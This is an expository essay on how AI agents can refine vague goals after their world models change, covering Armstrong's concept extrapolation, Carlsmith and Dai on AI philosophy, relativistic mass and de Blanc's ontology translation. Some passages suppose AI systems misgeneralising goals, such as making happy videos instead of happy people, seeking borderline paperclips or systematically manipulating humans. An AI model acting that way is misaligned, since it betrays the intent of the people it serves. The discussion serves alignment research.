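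Maher suggests that if a refined concept agrees with the ordinary one in known cases, it probably agrees in the disputed case too. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, reject this because the ordinary concept often leaves the disputed cases open, so there is no answer for the new concept to agree with. Their example is a machine that turns one person into two exact copies. They think there is no correct answer to whether both copies are the original person, and that this is not a defect in our concept of personal identity, which people developed for ordinary life. Likewise, if a new definition of "toy" matches the babysitter's twelve clear verdicts, that is no evidence that it is right about the chess set.

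Brun thinks one has to judge case by case whether a replacement changes the subject. Botanists define "berry" so that it includes bananas and excludes strawberries. That definition would be useless to a cook, but this shows only that it is unsuitable for cooking. Zoologists can likewise use "piscis" at work and still ask for "fish" at the market.

This reply works less well for goals. The town with whales in its bay has to decide whether to protect them, and it cannot protect them under one concept and refuse to under the other. If it adopts piscis as the content of its goal, it is pursuing a different goal. That may be a good decision, but the town needs a better reason than the greater exactness of piscis.

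### Why several replacements can be adequate

Brun gives two main reasons why one old concept can have several adequate successors. First, the criteria can conflict, and nobody has an exact rule for weighing them, such as for deciding how much similarity to give up for more fruitfulness. Second, he thinks a new concept is similar enough to the old one if it can serve the old one's relevant functions, and quite different concepts may be able to do that.

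The number two is an extreme example. Ernst Zermelo defined it as the set {{∅}} and John von Neumann as the set {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. These are different objects, so they cannot both be what people meant by "two" before set theory, but arithmetic works equally well with either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine similarly argued that any definition of an ordered pair will do if it makes two pairs equal only when their first members are equal and their second members are equal.

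This kind of branching is harmless, because sums have the same answers under von Neumann's definition. The choice between the two kinds of ecological stability does matter, because a manager who adopts one may act differently from a manager who adopts the other. Brun's account allows for both cases, but he adds that explication is not an end in itself, and that people must eventually argue for the requirements they place on a new concept and for the project it serves.

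### When the goal is what supplies the purpose

This creates a difficulty for final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. If the forest agency protects old forests to save owls that nest in hollow trees, it can ask which cut-off saves the most owls. But if protecting old forests is its final goal, it has no further aim by which to judge the cut-offs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing the explicatum (the precise concept that replaces a vague one) that suits a purpose requires a standard that doesn't depend on any of the candidates. Suppose an agency whose goal is to protect old forest can afford either 100 hectares of 130-year-old forest or 40 hectares of 250-year-old forest. If it judges the candidate definitions of "old forest" by the goal itself, each will come out best by its own standard.

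| Rule adopted | What the agency buys | Hectares of old forest by the 120-year rule | Hectares of old forest by the 200-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 years | 100 hectares, aged 130 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 years | 40 hectares, aged 250 | 40 | 40 |

Each rule is the better one to adopt when judged by its own standard, by 100 hectares to 40 for the 120-year rule and by 40 hectares to none for the 200-year rule.

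Some of Carnap's criteria still help. Whatever the agency wants, it has a reason to avoid a rule that is too vague for officials to follow or so complicated that applying it would use up the budget. But these reasons support 120 and 200 years equally.

The agency might give similarity more weight. Pinder takes up Jonah Schupbach's suggestion that the weight of each criterion depends on one's aim. One should put fruitfulness first to improve a science, and similarity first to shed light on an unclear concept. Putting similarity first seems right for a final goal, and it would give the town a reason to keep protecting its whales. But it doesn't help the agency choose between 120 and 200 years, because both rules agree with every clear verdict. Treating similarity as a matter of function doesn't help either, since one must know what a concept is for to say whether its replacement serves the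 same function.

Most agents have other goals, and these can break a tie. If the agency also wants to store carbon, it can choose the cut-off that stores more. It loses nothing by the standards of its original goal, which both cut-offs fit equally well. But if it also wants to save money, that goal may favor a different cut-off, and the agency then has to weigh the two goals, which may also be vague. An agency could also abuse this method by always breaking ties in favor of convenience, which would leave it with the least demanding version of every goal it has. An agent with only one final goal can't break ties this way.

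An agent may also have preferences about its own values. A person who is unsure whether her concern for "those who suffer" covers insects might want to be someone who errs on the side of generosity, or might want principles she can explain to her children. These preferences give her a real purpose for refining the concept.

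## How concept extrapolation handles rival refinements

An agent cannot always wait until some further purpose settles which of two refinements to use. Its model of the world may change while it is working, and it then has to decide what its old goal means in the new model. Stuart Armstrong, who coined the term "model splintering" for such changes, wants agents to handle them by concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from the setting where people defined it to a more general one. He thinks a concept can have several sensible extensions, so he needs to explain how to find the rival candidates and what to do with them.

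### From one imperfect model to the next

Armstrong studies the step from an agent's current model to its next one, and he assumes that both are imperfect. Someone who believes in exact boundaries or ideal reflection can instead measure a refinement by how close it comes to an ideal. One reason for Armstrong's approach is that nobody has a complete moral theory for an AI to approximate. People start with rules of thumb that work in familiar settings, and they can often recognize a good extension of a rule without knowing what a perfect rule would be.

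In the AXRP interview, he denies that human values have a true essence for alignment to reach. One of his favorite examples of a successful extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The writers did not intend that result, but he thinks it follows fairly directly from their words. Another example is legal equality, which he thinks captures much of what people feel about fairness, although a society that started again from those feelings might arrive at a different principle.

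Looking only at the next step also makes the problem smaller. If people remove most of the odd items before they reach a factory robot, the robot only needs a way to handle the few that people miss, rather than a theory of every object that could exist.

Armstrong also thinks an idealized agent could fail to notice when its goal stops making sense. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, could switch from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between explanations. It does this after every observation, so its calculations would treat this change like any other.

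To describe the step between models, Armstrong writes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments that the model covers, and Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. E contains ordinary conditions, and Q comes from the ideal gas law.

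A refinement is a new model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that applies at least wherever the old one does and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes new environments back to the old ones they correspond to. For example, the van der Waals equations distinguish gases by how much space their molecules take up, so "a liter of gas at room temperature" divides into a liter of nitrogen, a liter of oxygen and so on. The map q takes all of these back to the old description.

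Suppose the agent also has a reward function R in the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* in the new model such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that q connects to an old one. In other words, the new reward must match the old one wherever the old one applied, much as an admissible precisification must preserve the clear cases. Peter de Blanc had earlier proposed a different method for carrying a goal from one model to another. Armstrong's equation puts no condition on environments that correspond to nothing in the old model, and it is there that two refactorings can disagree.

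### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a factory handles two kinds of object: rubes, which are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs, which are furry blue eggs that glow. A sorting machine's initial model includes only color and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. Better sensors then let it also detect shape and glow.

On ordinary rubes and bleggs, the machine gets the same total whether it counts red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things. It also gets the same total from any weighted mixture

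R* = αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark

whose weights add up to 1. The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's mixtures gives cubes a weight of 1, smooth things and dark things 0.5 each, and red things −1. It penalizes redness, yet it still gives every ordinary rube a score of 1.

| Object | Counting red things | Counting cubes | Mixture that penalizes red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
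| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry red egg that glows | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Smooth blue cube that stays dark | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The mixture would work even if the machine could detect only an object's color. It could infer from Q that a red object is almost certainly also a smooth, dark cube, and so give it a score of 1. As long as the factory contains only ordinary objects, Armstrong doesn't count these differences as splintering.

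The reward splinters if the machine may encounter objects, such as a red egg, on which the reward's natural refactorings disagree. Without the restriction to natural refactorings, every reward would splinter whenever anything changed. If one more ordinary rube came down the line, for example, "count red things" and "count red things except that one" would both fit everything the machine had seen before but disagree about the new rube.

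Armstrong therefore requires a natural refactoring to match the old reward closely and to have a simple definition in terms of the new features. He admits that "closely" and "simple" are loose terms, and prefers to speak of degrees of splintering. He also admits that the choice of features matters, for instance whether the new model records temperature or the difference from a standard temperature. Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" raised the same difficulty, and the formalism doesn't remove it.

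Concept extrapolation helps a machine notice unforeseen disagreements between refinements of its goal. Suppose the machine learns to detect metals and finds that every rube in its training contained palladium, while many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. "Count the objects with palladium" is now a rival refinement to "count the red objects". The machine can report this even though neither it nor its supervisor considered metals during training, but the discovery doesn't establish whether the factory's owner wants the palladium.

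Splintering can also occur when the world changes and the machine's features stay the same. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may sort them by color and then mislabel a white cat as a dog. In the interview, Armstrong puts all such cases on a continuum, from asking whether a repainted car is still a car to replacing the basic categories of physics. That seems reasonable for deciding how to respond to splintering, but the cause matters more for preventing it. A designer might watch for unfamiliar animals if the change is in the world, but restrict how the machine revises its own model if the change is in its features.

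### The order of the steps

Natural refactorings can also depend on the route an agent takes. In another of Armstrong's examples, every red object in the training factory is a cube and every cube is red, but outside the factory color and shape vary independently. A machine starts with a model that contains only color and the reward "count red objects".

Suppose the agent first goes outside and later acquires a sense of shape. Outside, the only natural extension is to keep counting red objects, because it has no other feature to use. By the time it learns about shape, it already has a reward for every object outside, so it continues to count red ones. It gives a crate of three red eggs and five blue cubes a score of 3.

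Now suppose the machine acquires its sense of shape and goes outside at the same time. "Count red objects" and "count cubes" both fit its training, so the crate's score could be 3 or 5. The machine that took two steps ended up with the same knowledge but never detected an ambiguity. Natural refactoring, then, need not be transitive. That is, two natural steps do not always add up to one natural step from start to finish.

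The machine that took two steps resembles Edwin the islander, who could settle the meaning of "ave" without noticing that he had a choice. Armstrong recommends that a machine compare each new model directly with the one from its training, rather than with its latest extension. This reveals more candidates, including some that nobody wants. If the supervisor only cared about color, the machine that took two steps reached the right answer by luck, while the other machine could learn it by asking the supervisor.

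### Finding candidates and asking about them

Armstrong thinks people worry too much about choosing between candidate goals and too little about whether the right one is on the list. He says in the AXRP interview that many machine learning methods produce only one candidate, and his company, Aligned AI, has used image-sorting tasks to practice producing more. An AI that learns what "happy" means from videos of happy people may conclude that its goal is to produce more such videos. If its list also includes making real people happy, Armstrong thinks most of the problem is solved, because someone can tell it which goal to choose.

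He expects an AI with a good model of the world to find that second candidate, because the videos are much more closely connected to people's happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He presents this as a strong belief that he has not proved.

Asking people helps only if they have an answer to give. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. Today, a happy person usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts and a continuous sense of self. A future being might have some of these without the others. Armstrong says the question of whether such a being would be happy has no answer, and that people will have to choose which features to keep in the meaning of "happy". He still thinks some choices would be clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

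He calls asking a stopgap for today's systems. One difficulty is that a question must leave things out. If an AI described its plan by giving the expected position of every atom, the description would be accurate, but nobody would understand it. If it wrote a summary instead, it would have to decide whether to mention the suffering of insects, and that decision depends partly on what matters.

An agent can sometimes avoid the cases on which its candidate refinements disagree. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans usually differ clearly from everything else. The concept would be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, or if someone bred chimpanzees that could cope with modern life. People could widen the concept or decide not to create such chimpanzees.

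### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst

If an agent cannot ask and cannot avoid the case, Armstrong suggests that it act conservatively across its candidates. He wants it to become more cautious as its reward splinters further.

Suppose a robot in a care home has the goal "keep the residents happy" and two possible meanings for it. One is how cheerful the residents feel, and the other is how far they can pursue projects they care about. The robot scores three plans on each meaning.

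| Plan | Cheerfulness | Projects | Sum | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 2.30 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2.30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3.22 |

If the robot adds the scores, it will choose A or B and largely sacrifice one candidate. If it judges each plan by its lowest score, it will choose C. The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" that steers around the lava behaves similarly. Armstrong mentions adding the logarithms of the scores, which also favors C. Under that rule, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10, so adding a point to a low score helps more than adding a point to a high one.

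This is a form of diminishing returns, and Armstrong thinks people already use it to combine values they cannot compare exactly. Most people have no fixed view of how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but nearly every answer they might give would lead to a world with both art and living people.

All three rules need more information than the candidates provide. Suppose the care home starts measuring cheerfulness out of 100 instead of 10, multiplying each score by ten, or suppose it adds 10 to each score. The robot's choice may change even though nothing about the residents has changed.

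| Scores for cheerfulness | Best by sum | Best by minimum | Best by sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A or B | C | C |
| Multiplied by 10 | A | B | C |
| Increased by 10 | A or B | B | B |

Adding the candidates' scores requires a common unit, because otherwise the candidate with the larger numbers will dominate. Adding the logarithms of the scores avoids this problem, since multiplying one candidate's scores by 10 adds the same amount to every plan's total. But logarithms require a meaningful zero. A score of 0 has a logarithm of minus infinity, which rules the plan out, and a negative score has no real logarithm. The minimum rule requires both a common unit and a common zero.

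The designer could set zero at whatever would happen if the robot did nothing. This is sensible in many settings, but in a care home the zero point might be an outcome where residents go without lunch.

The result also depends on what is on the list. If the robot lists three nearly identical versions of the cheerfulness candidate, adding logarithms favors plan A, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 1 is greater than 5 × 5 × 5 × 5. The minimum rule still favors C, but under that rule a single far-fetched candidate can determine the decision. Two robots with the same candidates may therefore behave differently because their designers combined them differently, and the goal "keep the residents happy" doesn't determine which designer was right.

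Armstrong has also considered penalizing unfamiliar situations directly, with a term such as

R_M(e) = log Q(e)

where Q(e) is the probability of the situation e in the training model. Using logarithms to base 10, a one-in-a-thousand situation gets −3 and a one-in-a-million situation gets −6. He thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive by itself, since even the date will be unfamiliar once training is over. A taxi company might train a driving AI on trips in which every passenger survived and every car was yellow. The AI would then have no more reason to preserve the passengers than the paint. The company can allow the paint to vary and insist on the passengers, but it can do so only because it already knows which of them matters.

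### The blockchain objection

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised an objection based on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows to a new length nearly every day. Any concept might extend in the ordinary way, or it might reverse once the blockchain passes a length it has not yet reached. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. He might always want it high, or he might want it high only until the blockchain reaches that length, and low afterward. Both interpretations fit everything he has done so far.

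Once the blockchain is long enough, no conservative rule can combine these candidates usefully. If x is his balance, they give it values of x and −x. The sum is always zero, so the agent won't care how much money he has. The minimum is −x for any positive balance, so an agent maximizing it would empty the account. Logarithms don't work either, because at least one value is always zero or negative.

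Armstrong accepts that models splinter constantly and that the space of possible extensions keeps growing, but he argues that the range of useful extensions does not grow. He calls conservative combination a placeholder for a better method and concedes that it works badly for values in direct conflict. An agent that wants paperclips can compromise with one that wants people to flourish, since a rich enough world can have plenty of both, but an agent that wants people to suffer has no such compromise with one that wants them to flourish.

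Armstrong's main reply is that a real reversal should leave some trace. If Filan intended to get rid of his money on a certain date, he would probably have mentioned it or prepared for it. Without such evidence, Armstrong would ignore the reversed candidate, as scientists ignore "grue".

Armstrong also suggested that strange candidates may cancel out, because for every candidate on which Filan's desire for money suddenly reverses, there is another on which it suddenly doubles. Filan objected that if he averaged x with −x, he would stop valuing anything. Armstrong answered that the reversal and the doubling are equally arbitrary departures from a long record. But they cancel only partly. The average of x, −x and 2x is 2x/3, so the agent still wants money, but less than before. To cancel a reversal exactly, a candidate would have to triple the value. How much the agent wants money therefore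 depends on which strange candidates it includes and how it weights them.

Filan asked Armstrong how an AI would know which features to ignore. For example, a longer blockchain should change nothing, but everyone losing consciousness would be new and extremely important. Armstrong said simpler candidates should get more weight, but he doesn't want to rely on this too heavily. He relies more on the fact that people's other values don't suddenly reverse, and that people would say, if asked, that they didn't want them to. Programmers could also add a rule against reversals for no reason.

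These replies seem adequate for the blockchain case, because people have a settled view that the blockchain's length should not affect what they want. However, the replies work by adding information about what people care about, and Armstrong acknowledges that observations never establish someone's values without further assumptions. If people have no settled view on a new feature, such as the possibility of copying a mind, the same method may leave two candidates that deserve equal weight.

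### Value generalisation

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) proposes a research program to give AI systems this skill deliberately. He wants an AI to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that affects its values, work out which features should guide its decision, and then make the decision and criticize it, with outside help where possible.

Armstrong contrasts concept extrapolation with empirical generalisation, the ability to update one's features to keep predicting and influencing the world. Scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful. They refined the concept of heat but abandoned vitalism, the belief that a special force animates living things. But an AI with the goal "avoid human suffering" cannot abandon "suffering", even if its new physics doesn't include the concept, and has to find a successor to it. Armstrong also argues that with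 unlimited observations and computing power, an AI could learn everything it needed for prediction, but could not make the moral choices from observation alone.

He concludes that research on values will also make AI better at prediction, but that better prediction probably won't improve its values. His own program would therefore make AI more capable. He still wants to begin early, while the systems are weaker and easier to control.

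Armstrong also claims that only humans have "strong generalisation", the largely unconscious skill of staying oriented in novel situations while pursuing a goal. He says current language models lack this skill and probably won't develop it. He regards them as systems that recombine an enormous amount of training data, sometimes in impressive ways.

One of Armstrong's tests uses the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes then held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a Claude model that someone had grabbed "one of his fellows" by the neck and argued that this small, pale and rather stupid individual was not human. Claude recognized the resemblance to the story but still took the individual for a human. Armstrong faults it for never questioning the description. However, this was only one prompt, he admits it was misleading, and many people would probably have made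 the same mistake.

Mathematics is one test of the broad version of his claim. If an AI proves a theorem by a method nobody has used before, it has done more than rearrange what earlier mathematicians wrote, and the proof is evidence that it can work in unfamiliar territory.

It is weaker evidence that the AI would notice when someone has misdescribed a chicken. A mathematical conjecture has a precise statement, and a computer can check a proof of it line by line. Someone deploying an AI in a hospital or a war has neither advantage. Armstrong says his program doesn't depend on the claim about language models. If the claim is wrong, he thinks the research becomes more urgent, because AI systems will get better at empirical generalisation sooner.

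His point about values holds even if the claim about language models is false. A more capable agent can answer a question that already has an exact meaning, such as which of the warehouse worker's serial numbers are prime. But an AI reasoning about ethics has no similar way to check what counts as "suffering".

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more optimistic. It claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. That may well be right about preferences people already have, but it doesn't settle cases on which they have never formed a view.

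### Extending a concept in "our" way

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) describes philosophy partly as a way to extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to that question. People may still want them extended in a way that is "ours", even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

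For this reason, he wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy and avoids calling it "correct". If ethics depends on human psychology, teaching it to an AI would be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture. He suspects the same is true of some questions outside ethics. When science changes its basic categories, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies, only a human tendency to keep or drop it.

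On this view, an AI could make a mistake about pigs by extending the concept in a way that the people concerned would reject on reflection, even if there is no fact that all rational beings would recognize. This provides a standard for judging refinements, but it again raises the problem that reflection may not lead to a single result. Carlsmith accepts that people may differ in how they would extend their values, just as they differ in the values themselves. He therefore thinks one must specify whose philosophy an AI should follow, as well as whose goals it should serve.

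He expects that sufficiently advanced AI will eventually be able to extend concepts as people would, but he worries more about whether it will be disposed to do so. Armstrong similarly distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would consider best from one that follows it.

Carlsmith also questions how precise a concept needs to be. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not even build an AI that maximized paperclips as they understood them, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and they did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much optimization as an AI actually applies to it. An AI that keeps accounts without lying applies little to the concept of honesty, but one that tried to produce as many honest statements as possible might fill warehouses with things that barely count as statements. He adds that even an AI that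 isn't maximizing may end up at edge cases if it looks for the permitted act closest to a forbidden one.

The previous essay in his series, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that an AI with somewhat alien motivations could still follow instructions safely. He now applies this argument to methods of reflection. An AI might have a slightly different concept of honesty and extend it slightly differently, yet still behave honestly in the cases that matter.

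Carlsmith suggests that the features that make a case hard to classify often make it less important too, so the choice between many rival refinements matters much less. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But the pattern lacks much of what makes a dog or a tree worth protecting, so a wrong answer would probably do little harm.

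Manipulation is his main exception. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it is much less clear whether an emotional appeal is. An AI that can predict how each person will react to every sentence will constantly face cases that no human adviser has faced, and Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of humans could be a permanent catastrophe. Asking people may not help, because they may not understand the case or there may be no time. The AI may also know that their answer will depend on how it explains the situation, so it would have to decide which explanation is not manipulative before it could ask them what manipulation is.

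Wei Dai, who has warned for years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy, wrote a critical reply to Carlsmith. He doubts that existing methods can overcome slow, expensive human feedback on philosophical work or the lack of a final test of whether the work is right. Elsewhere, Dai says that AI training depends on either a lot of data or quick and cheap feedback, and that philosophy offers neither. He fears that AI could surpass people in most fields while its philosophy remained poor or distorted, and that by then it might be too late to stop. An AI might also appear competent at philosophy without having learned all its important parts.

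Williamson, the epistemicist, regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural science. If he is right, progress in fields such as mathematics may be a better guide to what AI will achieve in philosophy than Dai expects.

Dai also objects to the word "ours". Philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that a large part of human philosophy must be wrong. The designers of an AI could teach it their own way of extending concepts, which would impose that way on everyone else, or teach it every human way, which would include the mistakes. Dai finds neither option acceptable, nor does he find a compromise between them attractive. A compromise would also need a rule for how much each tradition counts, and people who reason differently about pigs may disagree about that rule too.

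## Whether a better world model singles out one successor concept

Physicists have several times replaced a model of the world with one that nearly everyone agrees is better, so the history of physics is a good test of whether an agent can refine its goals just by learning more. If every old concept had one clear successor in the better model, an agent whose goal used an old concept could pursue its successor instead.

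### Two heirs of Newton's mass

Isaac Newton's mechanics has a single quantity, mass, where Einstein's has two that could inherit the name. The rest mass m of an object is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass M is its momentum divided by its velocity, and grows as it moves faster:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's word partially denoted both. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument, no fact determines which of the two Newtonians were referring to.

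Nobody could have noticed the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass at everyday speeds. For a 1-kilogram brick on a truck moving at 30 meters per second, the two differ by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, or five trillionths of a gram. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the brick's rest mass is still 1 kilogram, but its relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. Each quantity preserves some of what Newton's theory implies about mass.

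| Newtonian claim | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| An object's mass is the same at every speed | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| The masses in an isolated system always add up to the same total | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | True only for a force at right angles to the motion |

Suppose a designer who knows only Newton's physics builds a machine to maximize the mass of the bricks in a vault. The machine later learns relativity and considers two plans.

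| Plan | Total rest mass | Total relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 11 one-kilogram bricks on a shelf | 11 kg | 11 kg |
| Send 10 one-kilogram bricks around a ring at 0.6 of light speed | 10 kg | 12.5 kg |

The shelf now satisfies the goal better on one reading, and the ring does on the other. Each reading is also ambiguous. Relativistic mass depends on the observer's motion, so the bricks on the shelf have a relativistic mass of 13.75 kilograms for someone flying past at 0.6 times the speed of light, although nothing in the vault has changed. The rest mass of a whole system includes the kinetic energy of its parts, so the bricks in the ring have a rest mass of 12.5 kilograms if the machine treats them as one object and 10 kilograms if it adds up their individual rest masses.

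Physicists now mostly use "mass" for rest mass. In *On the concept of mass in relativity*, Brown (2007) traces the change to journal articles and standard practice in particle physics. He describes a debate about which definition is most logical and least confusing to beginners. That sounds more like Carnap's explication than like discovering what Newton meant.

The dispute is also substantive. The physicist Matt Strassler objects that relativistic mass does not consistently measure how strongly an object resists a push. At 0.6 of light speed, a 1-kilogram brick resists a sideways push as if it had a mass of 1.25 kilograms, but a push from behind as if it had a mass of nearly 2 kilograms. Petkov defends the older concept in *On Relativistic Mass*. He says that mass measures resistance to acceleration, which really does differ between observers, and he finds the campaign against relativistic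 mass inexplicable.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field asks what people meant by "heavier than" before Newton distinguished mass from weight. If a rock on the Moon has more mass than a rock on Earth but weighs less, Field thinks there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense, although there would be if one rock had both more mass and more weight. He adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, so some of our terms may be indeterminate in ways we cannot yet know.

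An epistemicist would say that the old word picked out one of the two relations and that we cannot find out which. Field finds this "beyond belief". He accepts that some facts are unknowable, such as details of a black hole's interior, but thinks science needs to distinguish these from questions with no factual answer. Einstein and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz agreed that nobody could check whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to check.

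### Sparse candidates and ties

Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, is more optimistic that words keep their reference when theories change. He thinks whether they do depends on how close together the possible referents are. Suppose someone weighs a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each, and the scale reads 51 grams. The bag must contain ten coins, because it cannot contain 10.2. Norton thinks similar reasoning applies to mass. Newton's theory and Einstein's assign the same mass to the Moon, apart from tiny errors, and no similar property fits as well, so "mass" refers to the same property in both theories.

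Norton is answering Thomas Kuhn, who held that the two theories refer to different things because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's is convertible with energy. The reply has some force against Kuhn, since a theory can be wrong about a thing and still refer to it. But it doesn't rule out ties. If the scale read 52.5 grams, ten coins and eleven would fit equally well, even though no whole number lies between them. Norton also compares the two theories only at speeds far below that of light, where rest mass and relativistic mass are practically equal, and the machine with the ring operates outside that range.

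Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) helps explain when such ties matter. He considers the view that a scientific term refers to whatever fits the assumptions that define it. Nobody can list those assumptions exactly, but he thinks this imprecision usually doesn't affect what the term refers to. When it does, he recommends tightening the definition. "Mass" seems to be such a case. If its definition says that mass is the same at every speed, the term refers to rest mass, but if the definition includes the formula for momentum, it refers to relativistic mass.

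A physicist can easily redefine "mass" as either rest mass or relativistic mass, because the equations work with either quantity once everyone knows which one a symbol stands for. For the machine's owner, however, the choice changes which bricks the machine produces. Reference magnetism might favor rest mass because it doesn't depend on the observer. That is a reason to think rest mass is the more natural quantity, but it doesn't show that the owner wants more of it.

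### Temperature and felt warmth

Armstrong, by contrast, answered "No, not really" when Filan asked him in the AXRP interview whether physicists could have adapted concepts such as mass and energy to relativity in many ways. He gave temperature as an example of a concept with more than one successor. He added that physics might be a misleading example, because physicists may have discarded rival extensions. Relativistic mass looks like one of these discarded extensions.

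The two successors to the concept of temperature come from physics and physiology, and progress in one science does not remove the successor from the other. Physicists learned what a thermometer measures. Norton warns that the textbook answer, the average energy of moving particles, fails for heat radiation. A more general account is that two systems at the same temperature can come into contact without either changing. Physiologists learned how nerves produce the feeling of warmth, and that this feeling often differs from the thermometer reading. A person with a rising fever may shiver and feel cold, and capsaicin, the compound that makes chili peppers hot, activates a receptor that also responds to heat.

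A caretaker told to keep the residents warm could rely on the science of physical heat or the science of felt warmth. If a resident has a fever, the caretaker might take off a blanket under the physical meaning of "warm" but add another under the felt meaning. The caretaker can decide sensibly by asking why anyone wanted the residents warm, but a complete theory of heat would not contain the reason.

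### An agent that makes diamonds

One of Yudkowsky's examples does not involve human feelings. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an AI that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks exact because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the AI's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so the AI can only consider universes in which atoms are the smallest things. It then sees the results of nuclear experiments. The simplest explanation it can represent is that a gigantic computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls the AI's camera. The AI's goal is still exactly as written, but it will now try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer and ignore real diamonds.

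A more sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Even in this easy case, the new physics raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and the original goal doesn't determine the answer. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds but is heavier, and it decays into nitrogen over thousands of years.

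Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to think of human minds as wholes, but now know that minds have parts and that a chimpanzee has some of them but not others, such as the capacity for recursive language. Someone could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. Anyone who defines "person" in terms of brain regions is making that decision, whether or not they notice.

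The article suggests separating the two problems. A formal method might establish that carbon-12 counts and then identify doubtful cases for the AI to ask its programmers about. But the AI's concept of a programmer may need rebinding too, if it learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields. A real AI would probably face such problems well before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

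### De Blanc's translation procedure

An ontology is the set of basic categories in an agent's model of the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes a mechanical way to resolve such crises.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. A model therefore consists of a table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and observations.

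1. Take an old model, 0, in which every state has a utility, and a new model, 1, whose states have none.
2. Introduce a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that translates in the other direction.
3. Imitate the new model with the old one. To predict the effect of an action, translate the new state with φ, apply the old table, and translate the result back with ψ. Then imitate the old model with the new one in the same way.
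4. Adjust φ and ψ until the imitations are as accurate as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states into which φ translates it.

In step 4, the quantity to minimize is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. The sums cover movement between states, and the other two terms cover observations. Step 5 has the same form as Armstrong's reward refactoring, but de Blanc also explains where the map comes from.

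De Blanc tested the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best solution the program found, φ matched the new corridor's ends with the old ends, its second square with the old second, and its fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The new utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc mentions one other, barely plausible answer, in which the agent should stop one square short of the end because the corridor is longer than it had thought.

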